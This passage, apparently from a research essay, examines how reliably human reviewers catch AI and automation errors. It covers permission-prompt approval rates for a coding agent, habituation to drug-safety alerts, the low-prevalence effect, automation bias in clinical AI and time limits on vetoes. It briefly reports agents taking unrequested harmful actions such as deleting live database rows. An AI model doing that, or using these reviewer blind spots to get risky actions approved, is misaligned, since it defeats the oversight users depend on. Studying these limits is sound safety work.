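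The study also covers only openly harmful actions, not plausible wrong answers, omissions or harm spread over many cases, so 13.6% is not a general catch rate for human review. In the earlier experiment on permission policies, the rate was higher. Participants rejected between 33% and 60% of the prompts for unauthorized actions, although overreach is often harder to recognize than open harm. This is likely partly because unauthorized actions were common in that experiment, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw a single bad command among many good ones. The participants and tasks also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

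Finally, Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made the product the default. It also chose which commands counted as clearly dangerous. A different choice could easily shrink the gap of 75 percentage points, but would be unlikely to close it. Anthropic didn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier blocked in this study, and a reviewer can catch every dangerous command by blocking everything. This is less of a concern for the classifier, which blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions in Anthropic's earlier test. The study is good evidence that people in a routine coding session miss most of the openly dangerous commands they are shown, but weaker evidence of how much better the classifier is in everyday use.

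### What users do in everyday work

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's newer figures. When Claude presents a plan, they reject 39%.

The contrast shows that users are willing to reject proposals, but it doesn't prove that they review commands carelessly. Plans are rarer, usually easier to read, and closer to what the user cares about. A user may reject a safe plan because it gave them a better idea. If 39% of plans need changes and 3% of commands do, equally careful reviewing could produce both rejection rates.

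After 50 prompts, testers in the study rejected a clearly dangerous command about 5% of the time, barely more than the 3% at which everyday users reject command prompts of all kinds. If the testers rejected harmless commands at a similar rate, their decisions late in a session hardly depended on what the command would do.

Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. About 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are text instructions to the computer. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many had allowed the agent to run any program in a language such as Python, which allows nearly everything.

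These choices lower the catch rate, but approval statistics don't measure that effect. If users stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands in sessions with prompts and none in the quarter of sessions without them, and such commands were equally common in both, the overall catch rate would be about 10%. Standing rules would reduce it further. The 97% figure also covers only the prompts that users still see. People who have already allowed the most routine commands should see more worrying prompts on average, yet they approve nearly all of those too.

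Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions. In May and June 2026, it took sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data, and had a model grade them. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. This fits the tester study, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier jobs. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common such harm is overall.

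### Drug-safety alerts as a test of habituation

Medicine has a much longer record of people clicking through prompts. With drug-safety alerts, software checks a human's decisions, whereas in veto-only oversight a human checks the software's. But prescribers, like users of coding agents, are interrupted repeatedly, and clicking to continue is usually the fastest way to get back to work.

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of these alerts. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. In most of the studies, researchers also judged whether the overrides were appropriate, usually by checking the patient's chart against guidelines. The share they considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% overall, from 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts, and from 0% to 95% for alerts about drug combinations.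 Reviewers within a study generally agreed with each other, but each team developed its own criteria, which probably explains part of the variation. Five studies examined harm to patients, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm.

An override rate can't measure error because it depends on both how many alerts were worth heeding and how many of those the prescriber heeded. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts about drug combinations. It didn't assess whether the overrides were appropriate. The 92% rate could mean the doctors made no mistakes, if the alerts they overrode were irrelevant, or that they put many patients at risk, if most of the alerts were important.

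Multiplying the override rate by the share of overrides that were inappropriate gives a rough count of errors:

| Alerts | Override rate | Sampled overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doses, intensive care | 93.0% | 88.8% | 10 |
| Drug combinations, primary care | 60.2% | 68.2% | 19 |
| Kidney function, outpatients | 78.2% | 29.4% | 55 |

The intensive-care doctors, whose figures come from a study in Poly and colleagues' review, overrode the most alerts and made the fewest errors per alert. The numbers in the other two rows are less certain because the researchers deliberately sampled prescribers who overrode many alerts.

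The primary-care figures come from *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* by Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013). They studied practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, where a committee had already removed many unimportant alerts. They reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and judged 338 of the 496 (68.2%) appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure and heart rhythm disturbances, so removing unimportant alerts evidently didn't prevent serious mistakes.

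Even the appropriate overrides often depended on a promise to follow up. In 121 of them, the prescriber had selected "will monitor as recommended", but the charts showed that only 43 (35.5%) did the monitoring. Across all stated reasons, prescribers followed through in 214 of the 338 appropriate overrides, so only 43% of all 496 overrides were both appropriate and followed through. Choosing a reason from a menu can become as automatic as clicking "approve", even though it produces a record that looks like deliberation.

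*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) comes closer to testing habituation. It covers 4,120 alerts about drugs that can be dangerous for patients with poor kidney function. Prescribers who had received 20 or fewer of these alerts overrode 70% of them on average, while those who had received more overrode 90.5%. Of 289 sampled overrides, 85 (29.4%) were appropriate.

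Habituation would produce this pattern, but prescribers with more alerts might also have had better reasons to override them, such as patients who had taken the same drugs safely for years. If so, the heaviest overriders' decisions should have been appropriate more often than those of the other frequently alerted prescribers in the sample, but they were appropriate less often (28.4% compared with 31.6%).

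The share of appropriate overrides is no substitute for a catch rate either. Those two percentages are similar, but the prescribers differed widely in what they caught. The heaviest overriders dismissed 95.0% of their alerts, and the comparison group dismissed 78.9%. If we assume that every accepted alert was worth accepting, the heaviest overriders accepted about 7% of the alerts they should have, and the comparison group about 28%.

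The case for habituation is still weaker than it first appears. Over three years, the 40 prescribers who received the most kidney alerts averaged roughly one every three weeks. Alerts that infrequent seem unlikely to wear down attention by themselves. These prescribers also received other kinds of alert, and more than two-thirds of the heaviest overriders overrode those heavily too. They may have become used to alerts in general, or they may have been busier or more confident than their colleagues. A study that compares different people at one time can't separate these explanations. Anthropic's tester study at least shows a decline within sessions, though the mix of testers may have changed as the sessions went on.

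### Why people miss rare things

Experiments on visual search isolate the effect of rarity better, because researchers can control how often a target appears. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for targets in pictures somewhat like X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

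Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, reproduced the result with 20 people who looked for a tool among toys, birds, fruit and clothing. The researchers told them to treat the search like airport security, where nothing dangerous must get through, and warned them not to answer "absent" automatically. Half of them could press a key to correct their previous answer.

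| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed, no corrections possible | Tools missed, after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

The people who couldn't make corrections also gave fewer false alarms when tools were rare, down from 0.70% of the pictures without a tool to 0.06%. Using signal detection theory, we can calculate from these averages that they could tell tools from other objects equally well whether tools appeared in 50% or 2% of pictures, but required about 19 times as much evidence at 2% before reporting one. A rational reviewer who gives misses and false alarms the same relative weight at both rates would require 49 times as much, so by that standard these people raised their threshold too little.

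People in the second group initially missed 27% of the rarest tools, much like the first group, but then corrected most of those misses. They had seen the tool but had already pressed the usual key. Such slips are closer to habituation than to a reasoned judgment about the odds, though the two are hard to tell apart from error rates. The distinction matters for agents because many commands take effect as soon as the user approves them, so a user who notices the mistake half a second later may be too late to stop it.

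Slips are only part of the explanation. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports ways to reduce the effect, but also lists several earlier attempts that failed. Making people wait before they could answer didn't eliminate it, and neither did showing them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at. Filming people made them more accurate overall, but they still missed targets more often when targets were rare.

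*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough summary of this research and combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people consistently demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to distinguish targets from other objects didn't reliably change. The effect didn't differ reliably between novices and professionals such as radiologists and security officers. This suggests that expertise won't protect a senior developer from the effect, although an expert may still recognize more of the dangerous commands.

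The shift was larger in experiments that told people after each picture whether they had answered correctly, perhaps because repeated confirmation that nothing was there taught them how rare the targets were. Most reviewers of AI proposals get no such feedback, so laboratory figures may exaggerate the effect for them. But a user who approves a command and sees nothing go wrong gets similar feedback, which misleads them if the damage shows up later. Caruso and colleagues also found signs that small studies with large effects were more likely to be published. They could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects because the rest were reported without enough data.

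Most of these experiments made targets appear in 2% to 5% of pictures, and few went below 1%, where many AI errors presumably lie. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on rarer targets in a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Detection depended on how often each particular item appeared, so a reviewer who often catches an agent's usual mistakes could still miss an unusual one. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognize because players had hardly ever seen them.

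The evidence from medicine is mixed. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a researcher suggests that the rarity of cancer may explain about half of the cancers missed in breast screening, and that people have little voluntary control over the effect. However, Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology experiment in which rarity made no significant difference to accuracy. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no more misses when targets were rare, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

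Differences in viewing time may explain some of the disagreement. According to Fleck and Mitroff, radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, whereas participants in their experiment viewed 1,400 pictures and answered in under three seconds on average. A user who dismisses dozens of permission prompts in an afternoon is more like those participants. Someone who spends half an hour reviewing an agent's proposed change to a payment system is more like a radiologist, and the low-prevalence effect probably explains a smaller share of what they miss.

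### Steady automation and long watches

A system can lull people by performing consistently as well as by failing rarely. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested the effect of consistency. Forty participants flew a simple flight simulator on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to step in when the routine missed one. For some participants the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

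After about 20 minutes, participants were substantially worse at detecting the automation's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. The constant condition included both reliable and unreliable automation, so the rarity of failures probably isn't the full explanation. When a system behaves the same way for 20 minutes, people can settle on a fixed idea of how much attention it needs, while changes in its behavior give them a reason to keep checking.

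In a second experiment, monitoring was the participants' only task. They detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the automation was constant or variable, so the failures were easy enough to see. Detection seems to have suffered in the first experiment because people gave their attention to other tasks that would go wrong without them. That is often a sensible choice, and AI agents encourage it, since the main benefit of delegating to an agent is the freedom to do something else. Many participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted to do other things while the agent ran.

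This result is also a reason not to blame every lapse on the passage of time. Psychologists have found that vigilance declines in many kinds of monitoring, including detecting computer intrusions and supervising partly automated trains. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the classic vigilance experiments used brief signals. An observer whose attention lapses for a second misses such a signal for good, whereas in screening tasks the image stays until the reader moves on.

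Permission prompts, like items in screening, wait for a response, so a user whose mind wanders can come back and read them. Long hours mainly hurt oversight by making the user less willing to bother reading them. Under management by exception, commands scroll past as the agent runs them, and a short lapse can make the user miss the only sign of trouble. Declining vigilance therefore probably matters more for someone watching an agent work than for someone approving its steps one at a time.

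The European Union allows airport screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a stretch, though *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how screeners' performance changes over that time. Developers who supervise coding agents often do so for hours, usually while working on something else.

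## How seeing the AI's answer first changes the reviewer's judgment

A reviewer can read a proposal closely, with the evidence against it in front of them, and still approve it because knowing the AI's answer changes how they weigh that evidence. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. Following a machine's wrong advice is a commission error, while missing a problem because the machine gave no warning is an omission error. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can show clinicians a wrong answer to a case whose right answer is known and count how many accept it.

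### Why agreeing is easier than checking

Suppose a doctor examines a patient who is short of breath. Working alone, the doctor might consider pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and look for findings that distinguish them. If software has already suggested heart failure, the doctor may start from that diagnosis and ask only whether the findings fit. Swollen ankles fit, so the doctor may stop looking before giving any weight to a fever that points to pneumonia. Psychologists call these effects anchoring and premature closure, and doctors are prone to both even without software. As with permission prompts, agreeing is also less work than disagreeing, because a doctor who disagrees has to find a better diagnosis and perhaps defend it to colleagues.

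Deferring to the machine is often sensible, though. Suppose the software is right in 95% of cases and the doctor in 65%, and they err independently. When they disagree, the software is about ten times as likely as the doctor to be right. A doctor who knew these figures, and had no special reason to be confident in a particular case, should usually defer. That doctor would accept some of the machine's errors but correct many more of their own. Automation bias is deference beyond what the evidence justifies. To measure it, researchers need to know what the person would have concluded alone.

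In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) hypothesizes that a machine's answer can anchor clinicians' judgment. Experiments provide fairly good evidence of how often people follow wrong answers, but much weaker evidence of why they do.

### How far wrong suggestions pull clinicians

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

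| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on such cases would conclude that beginners using AI were as good as experts, and would miss the gap that appears when the AI is wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most easily swayed by suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was.

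Every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own. Accuracy also understates the catch rate, because a radiologist who rejects the AI's wrong rating but chooses another wrong one counts as inaccurate. Still, harder images alone are unlikely to explain a 60-percentage-point gap.

People trained to expect AI errors can still be misled by them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three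 of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received sound recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

That average understates the effect of the errors, because only three of the six cases contained them. If the errors did no harm in the other three cases, the loss was about 28 points in the cases they affected. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did may have been closer to 40 points. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have helped. It also had no group without AI, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice but can't show whether it is worse than no advice.

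A trial by Jabbour and colleagues, published in JAMA in 2023, compared clinicians' diagnostic accuracy with and without AI. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, 457 clinicians from 13 US states each viewed nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a standard AI model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' unaided baseline, while a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

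At those rates, AI would make clinicians less accurate overall only if the biased model gave more than about 28% of the advice. Few hospitals would mix two such models, but a single model can be reliable for most patients and biased when diagnosing one group. Average accuracy could then rise while that group received worse diagnoses than it would have without AI.

### Whether explanations help

About half of the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial saw explanations of the AI's advice, which were images highlighting what had influenced the model. These explanations didn't significantly protect clinicians from following wrong advice (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026, *From model failure to system harm*), even though an explanation should make a wrong answer easier to reject by letting the reviewer check the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

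Other experiments with simple explanations have also found little benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. It reached 88.5% when the system also highlighted the relevant parts of the scan, but that further gain was small enough to be due to chance. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs. The AI's suggestions strongly influenced the doses, but listing the factors behind each suggestion didn't increase that influence. Doctors' reports of whether they found the explanations useful didn't correlate with whether the explanations changed what they prescribed.

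Language models can give much longer explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each.

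Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 points above those without AI and 7.2 points above those who saw the bare answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognize and correct the model's errors. Their own figures on how often radiologists' diagnoses matched the AI's suggest otherwise:

| What the radiologists saw | AI's diagnosis was right | Radiologists matched right diagnoses | Radiologists matched wrong diagnoses |
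|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |
| List of five (first diagnosis) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |

Compared with a bare answer, step-by-step reasoning reduced false vetoes from 10–19% of correct diagnoses to 6–9%, with the ranges depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. The catch rate stayed at about 70%. The rest of the improvement came from GPT-4 being right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were equally good or bad in every format, the step-by-step version had no significant advantage.

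Radiologists who could read the AI's step-by-step reasoning rejected wrong diagnoses no more often than those who saw hardly any reasoning. This is discouraging because every wrong diagnosis in the step-by-step format came with faulty reasoning that they could have caught. A written argument for a diagnosis mostly directs attention to the findings that support it, and a radiologist who checks each step may never ask which findings are missing.

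Radiologists who saw lists of five diagnoses did much worse, although doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses to avoid fixing on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete and discourages people from thinking of other options. However, the model was wrong on different cases in each format, so its mistakes in the lists may also have been more tempting.

### Experts who hold to their own judgment

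Clinicians can also rely on AI too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant. The dermatologists marked each judgment on a sliding scale, then saw the AI's answer and could move the slider. The researchers told them the AI was 80% accurate, and it was wrong on five of the 24 lesions.

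On average, the dermatologists moved further toward right advice than toward wrong advice, but the difference was small. The counts show how rarely they changed their minds at all:

| First judgment | AI's advice | Cases | Final judgment right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 (99.8%) |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 (86%) |
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 (10%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 (0.5%) |

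Dermatologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer usually kept their own when the two disagreed. They kept 86% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but also 90% of their wrong answers when the AI was right. Their accuracy rose by only one point, to 65%, when following the AI every time would have given them 79%. This looks more like a general reluctance to change their answers than an ability to spot the AI's mistakes. Committing to an answer first probably helped them resist the AI's advice, and reviewers of AI proposals seldom do that.

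The counts also show that automation bias is easy to overestimate. When the advice was wrong, the dermatologists' final answer was wrong in 625 of 1,115 cases. In 543 of those, the dermatologist had already been wrong before seeing the advice, so the AI changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 82. Most of the AI errors that escaped a veto were therefore mistakes the reviewer had already made independently. Someone who saw only the final answers might attribute all 625 to the AI.

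Doctors may also gain little from an AI that outperforms them. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors had an hour for up to six cases, and those with GPT-4 were not significantly faster. They had to consult the model themselves, and an answer that doctors have to ask for may influence them less than one already on the screen.

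There is less evidence from ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which an algorithm could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors whose patients had used a chatbot beforehand from other doctors' notes. This is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot wholesale. But if a doctor occasionally adopted a wrong answer, a comparison of whole sets of notes could easily miss it.

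### Whether vetoes fall on the wrong answers

Rejecting the AI's answer helps only when that answer is wrong. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 clinicians at a hospital in Seoul diagnosed 100 images of the middle ear. Three months later, they diagnosed the same images in a new order, this time with an AI's predictions. The AI's main diagnosis was right for 95 of the 100 images. With its help, junior residents improved most, going from 54.4% of diagnoses right to 86.6%. Senior residents went from 65.0% to 93.8%, and professors, who had started at 78.7%, reached 89.7%.

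The clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of the 1,300 readings. In 395 of these, they switched to the AI's answer the second time, and 95.9% of their second diagnoses were right. In the other 104, they did not switch to it, and only 31.7% were right. The published totals imply that the AI was right in 64 to 69 of those 104 readings, so accepting its answer every time would have roughly doubled the number of right diagnoses among them.

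These clinicians were reasonably good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Over all 1,300 readings, they avoided at least 40 of the AI's 65 wrong answers (62%) and departed from only about 8% of its right ones. But right answers were 19 times as common, so even that 8% amounted to about 100 false vetoes.

A reviewer who rejects a correct diagnosis usually gives a wrong one instead, which can be as harmful as accepting an error. When a programmer wrongly rejects a coding agent's command, the result is often just a short delay, so the same pattern of vetoes could do more good than harm.

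When professors and senior residents rejected the AI's answer after initially disagreeing with it, they were right in 42% and 47% of cases, compared with 17% for junior residents. But the professors rejected the AI's answer about twice as often as the senior residents and ended up less accurate. The study included only three professors, so this could reflect their individual habits.

The study may make vetoes look worse than they would be in practice. Yi and colleagues inferred rejections by comparing two sessions three months apart, rather than having clinicians press a "reject" button. The clinicians spent a median of three seconds on each image, so some of the changes were probably slips. In 33 readings, a clinician who had originally agreed with the AI's right answer gave a wrong one the second time, which Yi and colleagues attribute to ordinary inconsistency. They also used only images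 on which two specialists had agreed, which may have excluded the difficult cases where a human objection is most valuable. The catch rate is based on only five images that the AI got wrong.

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, tested explicit vetoes. They asked 59 nurses and nine doctors to each accept or reject 21 AI recommendations, 11 of which were wrong. The participants rejected half of the wrong recommendations and 16.5% of the right ones. They reported trusting the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less on a seven-point scale, but often accepted them anyway, apparently because their doubt was too vague to prompt a veto.

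About 77% of these vetoes were correct, far more than in the ear study, mainly because more than half of the recommendations were wrong. If the same people rejected right and wrong recommendations at the same rates, but the AI made fewer mistakes, most of their vetoes would soon be false:

| Base rate of wrong recommendations | Share of vetoes that fall on wrong recommendations |
|---|---|
| 52% (as in the experiment) | 77% |
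| 20% | 43% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 1% | 3% |

Reviewers tend to reject less as errors become rarer, so the real shares would probably be somewhat higher. The experiment's own figures are also approximate. Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 missing responses as rejections, recruited participants through an online panel without checking their credentials, and told them after each case whether the AI had been right.

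Some vetoes have little to do with whether the proposal is good. In an experiment described in *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), 16 experienced air traffic controllers resolved simulated conflicts between aircraft. Each controller unknowingly solved the same conflict four times. In a later session, they received advice on that conflict that was presented as automated but was actually a replay of either their own solution or a colleague's different but safe one. They accepted their own solutions more often and more quickly, but still disagreed with them in 25% of cases.

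The controllers' own inconsistency explains the rejections better than a general distrust of machines does. Westin's analysis found that they kept to the same broad strategy, such as sending one aircraft behind another, but varied the details, such as whether to turn it left or right. Someone whose preferences vary from day to day will sometimes reject their own work, and will reject a machine's equally good work at least as often. General distrust probably isn't the explanation, because five controllers in a follow-up behaved the same in the simulator whether the advice supposedly came from a person or a machine, although five people are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

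The preference for familiar solutions can also lead reviewers to approve errors. Westin warns that automation designed to match its user's style can gain acceptance and trust regardless of how well it performs. A programmer might therefore be more likely to approve a faulty change from a coding agent that imitates their habits than a correct change that looks unfamiliar.

### Which wrong answers get caught

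People are most likely to catch a wrong answer when they have evidence that doesn't come from the machine. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, software gave most cases a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the software marked the case for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop it. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and nobody noticed until later, so the researchers could study how experienced staff had responded to real errors.

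Before the software arrived, staff investigated 58% of the cases that would have earned its mandatory label. Afterwards they investigated 71% of such cases, so they clearly paid attention to it. But they still dropped 43% of the cases labeled by mistake, even though dropping a labeled case required approval. Much of that 43% wasn't error detection, since they also dropped 34% of all labeled cases. The predicted risk was only one of their reasons for investigating, so they could reasonably drop a case even when its label was right.

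Staff were much better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high, which they rarely corrected except at the top of the scale. Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They were about equally likely to investigate cases that should have carried the mandatory label whatever score appeared, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The investigations mostly supported these decisions. Among investigated families with displayed scores between 11 and 15, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

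The fault often made the software read past events as zero, but staff could still find those events in the county's records and hear the details of the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that the staff had learned to make these decisions before the software existed. A score that is too high can be harder to notice than one that is too low, because it may conflict only with the absence of anything worrying rather than with something in the file. Staff may also have been more willing to risk an unnecessary visit than to leave a child in danger.

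Clinicians in everyday practice seem to catch a similar share of bad advice. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study of 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, where reviewers found harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 consultations. The harmful advice was absent from the clinicians' final notes in 48 of these consultations (42%) and present in the other 67, though some clinicians may have reached the same conclusion on their own. Accepting bad advice also doesn't always lead to measurable harm. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure whether or not clinicians had the AI.

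A veto is therefore most likely when the wrong answer contradicts plain evidence or something the reviewer firmly knows. This would explain why very experienced radiologists resisted wrong ratings more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, and why the dermatologists usually kept answers that were already correct. It also means that a reviewer is unlikely to catch mistakes they would have made themselves.

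Plausible wrong answers that are close to the right one are probably the most likely to pass. This is an inference from how people weigh evidence, since none of these experiments compared plausible errors with implausible ones. If pneumonia and heart failure both explain nine of a patient's ten findings, only the tenth counts against the wrong diagnosis. A doctor who starts from the AI's answer has to look for that finding and then trust it over the other nine and the AI. The error can still be serious because the two diseases need different treatment.

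## Whether the supervisor has time to intervene

A doctor who doubts a diagnosis can usually order another test before treating the patient. Someone who supervises a machine that is already acting may have only seconds, and a correct objection that comes too late prevents nothing. Such a veto works only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm can no longer be prevented or undone.

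Both sides of the condition are measured from the moment the machine goes wrong. The condition matters most under management by exception. Under management by consent, the system holds a bad action for as long as the reviewer needs, though the delay may cause problems of its own. Too little time lowers the visible share, v, and can also lower the rejection rate, h, when the reviewer recognizes the error but can't stop it.

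### A car that fails to brake

Suppose a car that steers and brakes by itself is traveling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) toward a stationary obstacle. Its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. Comfortable braking at 3 m/s² takes 150 m, so until the car is 150 m away, it behaves the same whether or not it has detected the obstacle. Emergency braking at 7 m/s² takes 64 m, which leaves the driver 86 m, or 2.9 seconds, to notice that the car isn't slowing down, decide that it isn't going to, and press the brake.

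A driver who starts emergency braking one second too late still hits the obstacle at about 74 km/h, or about 52 km/h if the braking starts half a second too late.

A failure to brake is harder to catch in a car that normally brakes late, because the driver has less time to intervene. If the car normally brakes at 5 m/s², it starts 90 m from the obstacle, and the driver has only 0.9 seconds between the first sign of failure and the last chance to stop.

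Drivers can gain time by braking before the car has clearly failed, but they will then brake for many obstacles the car would have handled. A driver who makes these false vetoes at every obstacle has stopped using the automation. Steering around the obstacle may take less room than stopping, if the next lane is free.

### The hardest task with the least practice

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation makes this kind of rescue harder. Most of the examples came from industrial plants, where operators watch an automatic process and take over when it fails. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then takes control mainly when something has gone wrong, after long periods of hardly touching the controls. Handling these failures demands more skill than normal operation.

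Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots in both directions. After a long spell of monitoring, the experienced operator may overshoot too, and then struggle to tell whether the original fault or the attempted correction caused a strange reading. Operators also find it harder to recall how the plant works. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills. Programmers who learned to write code before they supervised coding agents may be in a similar position to those first operators.

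Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to respond to a sudden failure must act on far less information, or spend time gathering more while the fault gets worse.

Automation can also leave the supervisor less time to intervene by hiding early signs of trouble. If a tank has a slow leak, a control system may keep the level steady by pumping in more liquid. The operator sees a normal level until the pump can no longer keep up, and by then the leak is serious.

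According to Bainbridge, manual shutdown is workable if the operator can leave the process alone for several minutes while working out what is happening. A failure that develops within a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response. Bainbridge wrote that "the process should not be built" if such a response isn't possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument that draws on other people's studies, and it doesn't measure how much skill operators lose or how quickly. Its advice on training implies that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice, but the owners of those systems see the least reason to pay for it.

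### Stepping in too early or too late

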